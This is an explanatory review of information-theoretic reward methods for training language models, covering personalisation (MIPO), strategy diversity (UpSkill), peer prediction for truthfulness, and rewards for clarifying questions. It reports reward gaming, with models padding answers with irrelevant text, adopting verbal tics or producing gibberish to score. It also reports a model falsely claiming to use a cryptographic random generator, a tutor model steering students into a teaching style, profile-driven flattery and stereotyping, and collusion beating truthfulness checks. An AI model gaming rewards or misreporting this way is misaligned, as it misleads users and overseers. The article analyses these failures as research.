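Nam and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models that could already follow instructions, using three sets of questions paired with descriptions of users. In two of the sets, people had chosen between replies, and GPT-4o inferred each person's preferences from those choices. So although the reward needs no human labels, human choices shaped some of the descriptions the models trained on.

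A larger model from the same family judged each reply against the one the person had chosen or, in the third set, against a personalised reply from GPT-4o. The table gives win rates averaged over the three sets, with ties counted as wins. The Llama rows can't be compared with the Qwen rows because the two families had different judges.

| Model | Description in prompt, no training | Mutual information under the model in training | The same reward plus an AI judge's score | SAMI | MIPO |
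|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 77% | 79% | 78% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3B | 79% | 79% | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 47% | 36% | 37% | 66% | 71% |
| Qwen 3B | 63% | 63% | 66% | 71% | 72% |
| Qwen 7B | 69% | 69% | 76% | 71% | 71% |

Nam and colleagues report these gains as percentages of the starting win rate: 51% for Qwen 1.5B, 3% for Qwen 7B and 13% to 16% for the others. For each model and dataset, they used the best result from several ways of choosing rejected replies, which slightly overstates MIPO's gains. Much of the benefit of personalisation came from adding the description to the prompt, which requires no training. This raised Llama 1B's win rate from 42% to 77%, and MIPO added another 12 or 13 points. In a separate test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, four judges from OpenAI and Google preferred MIPO's replies to the untrained model's 54% to 62% of the time.

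These win rates measure personalisation, which isn't the same as helpfulness. The judge's instructions were to give a 1 to a general response and a 5 to one that sufficiently addressed the user's preference, with no mention of accuracy. A judge following them would mark down the generic advice to the nurse even if it were the better answer.

It is also unclear how well the judges matched human taste. They agreed with people's choices about 92% of the time if ties count as agreement, but only 63% to 78% of the time if they don't. Counting ties can give a useless judge a perfect score. When Nam and colleagues tried Qwen 3B as a judge on one dataset, it gave almost every reply a 5 and scored 100% with ties counted as agreement, but 6% otherwise.

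One sample shows both the benefit and the drawback. A user who liked answers to consider dietary needs and cultural tastes asked why a character in a dialogue had agreed to go out for lunch. The character had said, "I'm longing for a nice salad." Llama 3B's default reply misread the question and named the coffee shop as the cause. After MIPO, the model gave reasons, including the character's wish for company. But it also suggested that the character might have a "cultural preference for salads", which fits the user's interests much better than the dialogue.

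### Mathematics and multiple choice

Questions with checkable answers have no user to describe, so the rejected reply is an answer to a different question. Nobody checks the chosen reply, so it may be wrong. Even so, Llama 1B's average accuracy on two mathematics tests and two multiple-choice science tests rose from 37.7% to 45.3%, a relative increase of 20%. The other models gained between 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points on average.

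| Llama 1B | School maths (GSM8K) | Simple word problems (SVAMP) | Easier science questions | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.0% | 51.7% | 44.0% | 33.2% |
| Imitating its own replies | 24.8% | 54.4% | 34.1% | 28.5% |
| MIPO | 29.5% | 60.1% | 51.9% | 39.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the correct answers | 24.8% | 55.9% | 66.2% | 43.3% |

The second row is a control that used the same chosen replies as MIPO but no rejected ones, and its average accuracy fell. MIPO's gain therefore came partly from the contrast with replies to other questions. Perhaps a small model sometimes writes an answer that has little to do with the problem, and the contrast makes such answers less likely.

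The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative. MIPO sometimes beat it without learning from correct answers, but the reinforcement-learning runs were erratic. Qwen 3B's score on school maths fell from 84.5% to 69.8% after reinforcement learning with correct answers, which suggests a poorly tuned run. The maths results also lack a comparison with random rewards, which can raise scores on their own. The school maths test had only 200 problems, so Llama 1B's gain of 7.5 points amounts to 15 more correct answers.

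### Why the frozen model limits both gains and drift

In the third column of the personalisation table, the reward is

log p(reply given question and user) − log p(reply given question)

and both probabilities come from the model in training. The shortcut that Nam and colleagues feared is easy to see here: the model only has to make its usual reply less likely when the user's description is missing, which changes nothing for users whose description is there. A frozen scorer rules this out.

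They believe this is why MIPO usually does better, and Qwen 1.5B's fall from 47% to 36% under the other reward fits that explanation. But they also changed the training algorithm, from DPO to an algorithm that samples new replies during training. SAMI, which scores with the model being trained, came close to MIPO for four of the five models. Comparing matched pairs of replies may therefore matter as much as freezing the scorer.

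A frozen scorer also limits what the model can learn, because it can strengthen only the links that the base model already makes between contexts and replies. If the base model connects nurses with night shifts, training will strengthen that connection. But no pair of the model's own replies will teach it that a certain medicine is dangerous with grapefruit if the base model lacks that information. In Nam and colleagues' runs, the model's ability to tell chosen from rejected replies stopped improving after 6,000 to 7,000 training steps. They also note that the signal weakens when prompts are very similar.

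The choice of rejected reply also matters. On one personalisation set, Qwen 1.5B won 39% of comparisons before training. It won 41% after training with rejected replies that answered other questions, 56% with replies to the same question for a different user, and 75% with replies written without any description. When Nam and colleagues used random strings of letters and numbers instead, it won 35%. Any model can tell a random string from a sentence, so it learns nothing about the user by doing so.

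### When a more specific reply is a worse one

He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, strengthen the same link without any training. Each time the model picks a token, they compute its log-probability with and without the user's description, and use

log p(token with context) + λ [ log p(token with context) − log p(token without context) ]

With λ at 0, the model behaves normally, and a higher λ exaggerates whatever difference the context makes. If λ equals 1/β, the result is nearly the policy that MIPO moves towards when its rejected replies are generated without the description, except that the adjustment is made one token at a time. Raising λ therefore gives a rough preview of what stronger training would do.

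In a study by He and colleagues, 15 people rated film descriptions written for fans of particular genres and found them more personalised as λ rose. The team deliberately paired films with genres that didn't suit them. For a comedy fan asking about *Blade Runner 2049*, the normal reply called it a thought-provoking science-fiction film and warned that it might not make the user laugh. At the highest setting, the reply described humorous exchanges between the androids and called one actor's performance "campy". The participants rated only how personalised each reply was, so the study doesn't show whether comedy fans were better off with the second description. On a test of science questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at a λ of 3.

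Current models already overuse personal details without such amplification. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions with and without a profile of the user. Some questions had answers that shouldn't depend on who was asking. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for leaving out irrelevant personal details. Without a profile, every model scored 99 or more. With one, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 97, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11. Profiles also lowered accuracy on standard tests of mathematics and knowledge by up to 4.3%.

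The stereotyping test used questions asking for advice. Wang and colleagues collected about 20 possible suggestions for each question and marked which would be useful to each of 50 invented people. GPT-5.4's replies included 87% of the useful suggestions when it had no profile of the person, but only 34% when it had one. The models left out different useful suggestions depending on the person's gender, age and physical health, often in line with social stereotypes. Personalisation is meant to narrow the list somewhat, but here it removed suggestions that would have helped.

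Profiles also made models more inclined to agree with the user. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the replies in that test also reversed position. *OP-Bench* (2026) found a similar shift towards flattering language when models could look up memories of earlier conversations. The models attended more to those memories than to the question, even after adjustment for length.

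None of these experiments involved training a model with an information reward. They matter for MIPO because its pairs can contrast the same two conditions, a reply generated with the profile and one generated without it. Training on that contrast strengthens whatever the profile changes, including stereotypes and flattery as well as useful adjustments. Nam and colleagues didn't test for these side effects.

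Wang and colleagues remedied part of the problem simply by having the model consider whether the profile was relevant before it answered. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had both a profile and memories, this raised its score for leaving out irrelevant details from 16 to 91. But the share of useful suggestions rose only from 31% to 39%, so the profile still influenced the advice even when the reply no longer mentioned it.

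Nam and colleagues see personalisation as a way to make AI writing less uniform. After MIPO, a standard score of overlap in wording between replies fell from 0.31 to 0.26 for Qwen 1.5B, but hardly fell for Qwen 7B. However, replies can vary more between users while each one offers fewer options, leaving out suggestions its reader could have used.

SAMI also rewarded the model for following bad principles as closely as good ones. Its constitutions included the opposites of good principles, some of which favoured harmful content. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could produce models that follow harmful principles. They expect the benefit to outweigh this risk, because a model that follows its developer's instructions more closely should be harder to misuse. Their tests measured only how well the model followed the good principles, so they don't show whether this expectation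 is right. A developer could leave the harmful opposites out of training, but the model might still become more obedient in general, just as it became more obedient to summary principles it had never seen.

### Peer prediction: information shared with other models

A reward that ties a reply only to its prompt has no way to notice that the reply is false. Peer prediction, a method from economics for getting honest answers out of crowds, compares it with what others answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to train language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one of those answers is, both before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model earns

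log p(first answer given second answer) − log p(first answer)

The reward is the pointwise mutual information between two answers. If reading the second answer raises the expert's estimate of the first answer's probability from 10% to 40%, the model that wrote the second answer gets a reward of 2 bits. An answer that doesn't help predict other answers scores zero, and a misleading one can score below zero.

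Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, with one copy told to deceive, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as DPO pairs. Training on these pairs restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The method worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that hadn't learned to deceive, so the results are evidence that the method recovers honesty, not that it adds knowledge.

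A small expert often works better than a large one. A strong expert can already work out the likely answer, so reading another answer gives it little new information. The correlation between the scores and whether an answer was correct was 0.19 with an expert of 500 million parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion.

The method has a mathematical guarantee of truthfulness. If everyone else answers honestly, no model can increase its expected reward by lying, and no other stable arrangement gives higher rewards. But the proof assumes that all the models and experts share the same prior, meaning that they agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker version that allows priors to differ within limits, as long as there are many models and experts and all of their priors come from the same population. A model could then gain only slightly by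 lying.

In both versions, honesty means reporting what the model believes, so a sincere mistake counts as honest. Neither proof covers collusion, in which several models coordinate their lies. In an experiment with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one of the four models was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. Results were better with a smaller expert, though still mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

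The method's reliability also varies by subject. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ more outside science and mathematics, which would make the guarantee's assumptions less realistic there.

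## Do rewards for distinct strategies produce useful variety or idiosyncrasy?

MIPO ties a reply to a prompt or a user, which already have meaning. UpSkill (Shah and colleagues) instead ties it to an arbitrary label, the strategy variable, in the hope that each label will come to represent a different way of solving a problem. But the reward only requires replies under different labels to be distinguishable, so changing the opening word can satisfy it as well as changing the method can.

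### How UpSkill works

Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward tends to make a model's attempts at a question more alike. This is a drawback when a program can check many attempts and keep the one that works, as with code that has tests. The usual measure in such cases is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

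pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of five is right is 83% when the attempts are independent, compared with 30% when they are identical.

During UpSkill training, the model writes several replies to a question under one of five labels, drawn at random, and each token in a reply earns

log [ p(token under this label) / average of p(token) over all five labels ]

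where every probability also depends on the question and the text so far. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under "Strategy 3" and 0.1 under each of the other labels, the average is 0.18 and the token earns 1.47 bits. A token that is equally likely under every label earns nothing. A reply's information reward is the sum over its tokens, so a longer reply has more chances to earn it.

The full reward is

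correctness + α × information reward − β × KL penalty

Correctness is scored as 1 or 0. The KL penalty compares the original model with the average of the five strategies, so one strategy can be unusual as long as the others balance it. At test time, the model makes one attempt under each label.

### An arithmetic puzzle and school maths

Shah and colleagues first tried UpSkill on a very small network that was given three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. Given 2, 3 and 6, for example, both "2 × 3" and "6 ÷ 3" are right. When trained for correctness alone, the network gave one answer per puzzle and got 79.3% right, whether it had one attempt or five. With the information reward added, it got only 39.0% right with one attempt but 89.7% with five. It had learned to use different operations under different labels, and under one label it tried only division and remainders.

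Those runs had no KL penalty. In a second set of runs from an equally capable starting network, training with only a correctness reward and a KL penalty gave scores of 91% to 92% with one attempt and 93% to 94% with five. Adding the information reward lowered the five-attempt score at every setting tested. It helped a weaker starting network by about 3 points on average at the best settings.

The main experiment used 2,000 school maths problems from GSM8K for training and 500 for testing. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@5. With labels, pass@1 is the average over the five strategies.

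| Training reward | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4%, 86.0% | 77.0%, 90.4% | 31.2%, 70.4% |
| Correctness | 58.5%, 89.8% | 84.2%, 93.2% | 36.2%, 75.6% |
| Correctness and information | 64.7%, 93.0% | 78.0%, 94.0% | 20.4%, 60.6% |
| Information only | 61.6%, 91.2% | 75.2%, 91.2% | 21.8%, 62.0% |
| Information with KL penalty | 55.0%, 90.0% | 77.6%, 92.8% | 30.2%, 71.2% |

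For Qwen, adding an information reward to the correctness reward raised pass@5 by 3.2 points, or 16 more problems, and pass@1 rose too. For Llama, it raised pass@5 by 0.8 points, or four problems, but pass@1 was 6.2 points lower than with correctness alone. The third model, a small one trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger model R1, finished well below where it started, and its runs often ended in endless repetition of a single word or phrase. Shah and colleagues suspect its small size and heavy earlier training made it fragile.

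These figures also exclude runs that collapsed or in which the information reward failed to rise. Shah and colleagues tried four settings per model with both rewards, and kept three runs for Qwen and one each for the other two models. The gains didn't carry over to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, where Qwen did about as well as after correctness training and Llama's pass@5 fell from 72.6% to 68.3%.

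The information reward typically stayed low for a while and then jumped within about 250 training steps. In the two runs examined closely, over 60% of the improvement in accuracy came during that jump. This suggests that the information reward contributed to the gains, although the model was also earning the correctness reward then.

Training on the information reward alone, without checking answers, is a cleaner test. It raised pass@5 by 5.2 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. But these runs often collapsed, and the figures come from the last checkpoint before collapse (step 800 of 2,000 for Qwen and step 200 for Llama). With a KL penalty, the R1-distilled model's performance no longer declined.

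Qwen's pass@1 rose by 8.2 points in the same test, which is surprising because the reward ignores whether answers are correct. Shah and colleagues did not compare it with random rewards, which can also raise scores. Answer format may also have contributed. When a reply had no answer tag, the scoring program took the last number in it, so ending more replies with the answer would raise the score even if the reasoning didn't improve.

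### When does more information mean more right answers?

Shah and colleagues also prove a lemma that links pass@k to I, the mutual information between label and reply for a given question. It rests on two assumptions. One is that the strategies, averaged together, behave exactly like the original model. The other is that strategies with different replies also have different success rates:

|strategy's success rate − original success rate| ≥ η × distance between their reply distributions

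for some η above zero. The lemma then concerns the gap between the original pass@k and 100%. The share of that gap that the strategies close is

at least 1 − exp(−C₁ η² I²) and at most 1 − exp(−C₂ I)

where C₁ depends on k, and C₂ depends on k and the success rate of the best strategy.

The benefit of using two strategies depends on how often each one succeeds. Suppose the original model gets a problem right half the time, and the model now makes two attempts, one under each of two labels. If both strategies also succeed half the time, at least one attempt is right 75% of the time, the same as for two attempts by the original model, however different the strategies are. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, the figure rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. The average success rate is still 50%, so the gain comes entirely from the difference between the two rates.

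Purely cosmetic differences between strategies violate the assumption about success rates. If two strategies differ only in their opening word, their replies have different distributions but the same chance of being right, so no η above zero satisfies the assumption. At η = 0, the lower bound is 1 − exp(0) = 0. The upper bound still holds because its proof doesn't use that assumption. This kind of gain therefore requires information between label and reply, but that information doesn't guarantee a gain.

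The main runs don't satisfy the assumption about the average either. Qwen's pass@1 rose from 53.4% to 64.7%, so its average strategy no longer matched the original model. The run with information and a KL penalty comes closer, since its pass@1 rose only to 55.0%. Its pass@5 rose from 86.0% to 90.0%, while the share of problems on which most of the five attempts were right fell from 55.0% to 45.6%. This would be expected if the strategies had become more uneven, so it gives the lemma some support.

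### Why a verbal tic can score as well as a new method

Mutual information depends on which outcomes go together, not on what the outcomes are. If f is any one-to-one recoding, then

I(f(X); Y) = I(X; Y)

Swapping the labels around changes nothing, and neither does translating every reply into a code, provided that no two replies become the same.

Suppose a model has two labels. It always begins with "Well" under "Strategy 1" and "Okay" under "Strategy 2", and everything after that is the same. A reader can identify the label from the first word, so the mutual information between label and response is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely labels. Using algebra under one label and trial and error under the other would also give at most 1 bit. UpSkill's reward adds up over tokens, so repeating the label's opening word in every sentence would earn even more.

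The correctness reward is the same in both cases if they lead to the same answers. The KL penalty can discourage tics, but only those that were rare in the original model's outputs. If the original model opened with "Well" 1% of the time and "Okay" 1% of the time, using each half the time would add log₂(0.5 / 0.01), or 5.6 bits, of divergence. But if the original model divided its openings evenly between "First" and "To start", assigning one to each label would add none. The tic is probably also easier to learn, since the model has to change only one word.

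In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) formalize this argument for a different training method, in which a network infers a hidden label from each reply. They prove that the label's meaning can change from one question to the next without any loss of information, so "Strategy 1" could mean algebra for one problem and trial and error for the next. A label for a superficial feature can even carry more information than a label for the real strategy. If a model uses one method for 90% of its replies and another for 10%, a label for the method carries 0.47 bits, while a label for whether the reply is longer than the median carries 1 bit.

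To fix this, Altabaa and Lafferty give more weight to the tokens that are hard for the original model to predict, on the theory that the model chooses between approaches at those tokens. In tests with small Qwen models, the labels matched real procedures, such as bubble sort and merge sort, and kept their meaning across problems. Standard training left the labels unused, and giving more weight to predictable tokens instead made the match worse. But the test was easy in an important respect, because the models had learned from worked solutions in which the problem and the procedure determined every token, leaving few quirks of style for a label to pick up.

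### Private codes in referential games

Researchers who train programs to communicate have seen similar shortcuts. In a referential game, a speaker sees a target, such as one picture among several, and sends a message to a listener. The reward depends on whether the listener picks out the target. To score well, messages must carry information about the target, but they don't have to mean what they would mean to a person. Researchers use the term "language drift" for the gradual departure from ordinary usage. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) distinguishes three kinds. In structural drift, the messages stop being normal sentences. In semantic drift, the words lose their usual meanings. In pragmatic drift, the listener interprets a message differently from the way a person would.

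*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) gives an example of semantic drift. Speakers with a large vocabulary learned to communicate successfully about pictures of coloured shapes, including new pictures, with the listener they had trained with. But they rarely used words for shapes or colours, and they did worse with a listener they hadn't trained with. In a simpler game used in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), listeners correctly reconstructed some objects from messages that described them incorrectly.

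Pragmatic drift can occur even when every message is true and fluent, so checks for accuracy and fluency can miss it. In an experiment in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), the speaker could only choose among accurate captions for the target picture. After the speaker and listener had trained together, the listener identified the target from these captions significantly more often than people did, so the choice of caption had itself become a signal between them.

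*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) points out that keeping the listener fixed during training largely prevents semantic drift, although a speaker can still exploit statistical oddities in the listener's behavior. MIPO's frozen reference model resembles a fixed listener, but UpSkill's scorer changes during training, so the writing and the scoring can drift together.

### What UpSkill's labels came to mean

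Shah and colleagues describe the five strategies of one Llama model, which was trained with a stronger information reward and a higher learning rate than the model in the table.

| Label | Typical reply | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-referential and chaotic | 54.6% |
| 2 | Clean, step-by-step solution | 75.2% |
| 3 | Narrative, beginning with a restatement of the problem | 79.2% |
| 4 | Very long explanation | 76.4% |
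| 5 | Much like label 2 | 72.2% |

These are mostly differences in style. The success rates vary, as the lemma requires, but largely because one strategy is bad. They average 71.5%, compared with 77.0% for the untrained model. A Qwen model learned other distinctions, including answering in Spanish, in Chinese and in programming syntax. Such answers would be less useful to someone who had asked in English, but they could still help a checker, since a model's wording is part of how it works out an answer and a different language may lead to different mistakes.

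The longest sample is a laundry problem answered under two labels. Both replies use the same divisions to find that David does 100 pounds, then that Raymond does 200, and then subtract. Only one reply uses the letters D and R for the unknown amounts. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that differences between tokens "tend to reflect formatting or paraphrasing". In the worst runs, each label got its own kind of gibberish, which identified the label perfectly but didn't answer the problem.

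They also tried measuring the mutual information between the label and an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture a reply's meaning. The estimate came from only 30 replies per question and was too noisy to train on reliably. Training on it occasionally helped the R1-distilled model, but some of Qwen's strategies became incoherent or repetitive. Raising the number of labels to 10 or 20 didn't improve pass@k either, perhaps because school maths problems seldom have that many different solutions.

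### Which safeguards help?

Other researchers have rewarded replies for differing from one another, without using labels. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) trained a model this way on GSM8K, using a program that checked only the final answer. The model learned to give the correct answer first and then add irrelevant text, which made its replies more diverse. When replies that had little to do with the question received less credit for diversity, the model added text that was only superficially related to the question. The problem did not occur when a reward model scored the whole reply.

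Checking correctness helps more when wrong replies can't receive the diversity bonus at all. In a comparison of several versions in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), replies became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply when wrong replies could receive the bonus. A length penalty kept replies shorter, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct replies largely avoided both problems.

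*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle by multiplying correctness by diversity, and compared two measures of diversity. The first was the share of a reply's four-word sequences that appeared in no other reply to the same question. The second was whether a classifier labeled two solutions as using different strategies. The table gives averages over four mathematics competitions for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

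| Reward | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × unusual wording | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × different strategy | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The wording reward led the model to switch languages, or to finish a solution and then reflect on how hard the problem had been. The classifier reward produced real gains on both measures. However, the classifier was trained on a larger language model's judgements of which strategies differ, so its reward is not purely intrinsic.

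Cruder measures can work when they limit the total reward. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a capped reward that counts phrases marking a change of approach and favors phrases not yet used. In a sample of the trained model's output, 83% of these phrases accompanied a real change in the reasoning. Some of the others accompanied repeats of the same calculation.

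In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) gave a bonus to replies whose patterns of activity inside the model were unusual compared with those of other replies to the same question. The bonus never exceeded 1, and the model also earned a reward for correct answers. On a hard mathematics competition, a Qwen model trained this way did as well with 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained one did with 256. When Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure without training, to select replies from a large pool, it did not help the weakest models and sometimes hurt their performance. It also failed on replies generated with extra randomness, probably because incoherent text looks novel too.

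Rewarding differences in meaning isn't enough by itself to sustain meaningful variety. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), groups of language models held long conversations and were rewarded for writing text that differed in meaning from what they had already written. Measured diversity rose, but the models soon introduced almost no new words.

The KL penalty has the clearest support in Shah and colleagues' experiments, where it kept the small network's answers varied and stopped the R1-distilled model's decline. Neither result shows that the penalty prevents quirks that seem harmless.

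Outside mathematics, Li and colleagues replaced the correctness check with a reward model that scored the whole reply. The resulting replies were more varied than those of a model trained for quality alone, and judges preferred them. But some of the variety was dubious. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 53 all four times. After training, it gave 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of the four replies contained a claim to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator.

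## Does rewarding a model for learning about its user produce good questions?

UpSkill's labels are arbitrary, so a model can earn its reward without learning anything about the problem or the reader. In conversation, an information-gain reward is for learning something real that the model can't see, such as how a student likes to learn or which year a question refers to. The model has to get this from the user, usually by asking. In simulations, such rewards have taught models to ask fewer and more specific questions. But one model learned to impose a teaching style on its students, and another kept repeating an empty question because the simulated user kept answering it.

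### Fitness clients and students

Wan and colleagues began with two weaknesses of RLHF in long conversations. The reward arrives only after the last turn, so it gives little guidance about which early question mattered. And if most users are of one type, a model can score fairly well by treating everyone as that type. Their method, CURIO, adds a reward at every turn for learning the user's type. One language model plays the user and another scores the finished conversation. After each turn, a classifier reads the transcript and assigns a probability to each user type.

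In the first test, the model in training acts as a health adviser, questioning a simulated client over several turns and then recommending an exercise strategy. The client's profile determines which strategy is right, and the model gets the final reward only if it recommends that one. After supervised fine-tuning, it succeeded 54% of the time. RLHF over whole conversations raised this to 68.5%, and the best version of CURIO reached 87.5%.

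The model trained with RLHF alone also did much worse with new clients than with those it had trained on. Wan and colleagues suspect that it had memorised which superficial details went with which strategy. CURIO narrowed the gap, which they attribute to the model learning to ask questions that distinguish one client from another.

The health adviser's job is mostly to find out about the client. In the second test, the model must teach a topic to a simulated student, and knowing how the student prefers to learn is only part of teaching well. Google's Gemini compared pairs of conversations, once on how well they suited the student's true preference and once on overall quality.

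### Six rewards for the same knowledge

Wan and colleagues tried six versions of the reward. In the table, b is the probability that the classifier assigns to the student's true type, and H is the entropy of its probabilities over all types. "Old" and "new" mean the values before and after the current turn.

| Version | Reward for the turn | Uses the true type? | Total depends only on start and end? |
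|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | new b | Yes | No |
| Change in accuracy | new b − old b | Yes | Yes |
| Change in log accuracy | log(new b) − log(old b) | Yes | Yes |
| Certainty | −(new H) | No | No |
| Change in certainty | old H − new H | No | Yes |
| Information gain | D(new belief ‖ old belief) | No | No |

The last column matters because a conversation has no fixed length. Suppose b starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after one turn and 0.9 after two, and then stays there. Under the accuracy reward, a two-turn conversation earns 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, and a ten-turn conversation earns 0.7 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.8. The last eight turns taught the model nothing, but they account for most of its reward. If we subtract 0.5 from each turn's score, so that a blind guess earns nothing, the longer conversation still earns more, 3.8 compared with 0.6.

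The change in accuracy behaves differently because each turn's "new b" is the next turn's "old b", so everything in the middle cancels:

(b₁ − b₀) + (b₂ − b₁) + … + (b_T − b_{T−1}) = b_T − b₀

Both conversations now earn 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because the intermediate values of b cancel in a telescoping sum. The model gains nothing by continuing to talk after it has learned the student's type, and it can't earn the same improvement twice by letting b fall and raising it again.

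Information gain, however, can reward a model repeatedly for moving the classifier's belief back and forth. If the belief goes from 50% to 90%, back to 50% and up to 90% again, the rewards for the three turns are 0.53, 0.74 and 0.53 bits. The total is 1.80 bits, even though one turn could have produced the same final belief. Rewarding the change in certainty would give 0.53 bits in total.

The telescoping versions are examples of potential-based reward shaping. A potential Φ is a score attached to each state, here the accuracy, log accuracy or certainty so far, and the extra reward for a step is

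γ Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. A standard theorem shows that adding a reward of this form doesn't change which policy is best, although it can make that policy easier to find. For a conversation that ends, the theorem also requires Φ to take the same value at every ending, usually zero. Without that condition, the model still earns something for finishing with an accurate picture of the user, which may be desirable but does alter the goal.

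All the accuracy-based rewards made the lessons significantly more personalised than RLHF alone did, but they often lowered quality. The telescoping rewards lowered it less than the others, as expected if needless turns caused some of the drop. Only the reward for the change in log accuracy improved quality over RLHF, and Gemini rated the resulting conversations significantly higher than those from every other version. One possible reason is that the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.01, accuracy falls by 0.49, while log accuracy falls by 5.6 bits.

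### Making the student easier to classify

With rewards based only on certainty, the teacher did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one conversation, the student said they preferred storytelling, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". The classifier reads the teacher's words as well as the student's, so a lesson full of hands-on activities can make it confident that the student is a hands-on learner.

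Basing the reward on each student's true type removes this incentive. Suppose half the students prefer stories and half prefer activities, and the classifier starts at 50% for each. One teacher asks a good question, and the classifier then gives 90% to each student's true type. Another teacher pushes everyone towards activities, and the classifier then gives 90% to "activities" for every student, including the half who prefer stories.

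| Average reward | Good question | Pushing everyone towards activities |
|---|---|---|
| Change in certainty | +0.53 bits | +0.53 bits |
| Change in accuracy | +0.40 | 0 |
| Change in log accuracy | +0.85 bits | −0.74 bits |

The certainty reward is the same for both teachers. With a grounded reward, pushing raises accuracy on one half of the class by as much as it lowers accuracy on the other, and it causes a net loss in log accuracy. The teacher doesn't know the student's type in advance, so the only reliable way to earn the reward is to get evidence from the student. In the experiments, the accuracy-based rewards avoided the problem.

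RLHF alone produced a similar failure. When the model that scored finished conversations wasn't given the student's type, the teacher ended up using "role-playing video", a style that scored well although none of the students preferred it. Any score that doesn't depend on what the user wants can therefore lead to controlling behaviour.

The protection also depends on when the true type is recorded. Wan and colleagues assume that it is set before the conversation and doesn't change. With real people, a developer might find it easier to ask about preferences afterwards. A teacher who had talked a student into preferring activities would then earn the full grounded reward.

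### Scoring a single question

Clarifying questions are a narrower case, where the user wants something specific but has left out a detail, and the model can either ask for it or guess. Three methods from 2026 reward a model for asking, and each measures information about something different.

CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, introduced, measures information about the correct answer. One user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table has a figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the user says 2019. A frozen model then computes

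log p(correct answer given the conversation) − log p(correct answer given the conversation without the user's reply)

If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct figure from 20% to 80%, the gain is 2 bits. An untrained model asked for "more context". The user only repeated the question, and the model then gave a wrong total.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures information about the user's whole instruction. It uses τ-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by using tools such as order records. A separate small model, the clarifier, looks at the result of each tool call and may ask the customer a question. Its reward is the change in the average log-probability per token that it assigns to the customer's true instruction.

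In one case, a customer wanted to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones. When the clarifier asked whether she still wanted the grey pair, the reward was −0.05, because her answer added text but no new facts. When it asked how she wanted to pay, she gave a gift card number, and the reward was 0.65.

The two formulas score leading questions differently. CIGAsk keeps the question in both halves of the comparison and deletes only the reply, so a question can't raise the score by containing the answer. The other formula includes the question in only one half, so a lucky guess such as "Is this about your gift card?" could raise the score even if the customer's reply added no information.

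*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on a count of facts instead of probabilities. The researchers took 4,930 detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant, listed the goals and details in each, and removed some of them. "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points" might become "Help me work on this article". A question earns more reward the more of the removed goals and details it brings out, up to a cap.

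Like Nam and colleagues with MIPO, Li and colleagues found that a frozen scorer works better. When the model in training scored its own questions, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous queries and gave worse answers than a model trained without an information reward. They trained each version only once, but the difference was large. Deng and colleagues let the clarifier score itself without a similar collapse, so freezing isn't always necessary.

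### Learning when to stay silent

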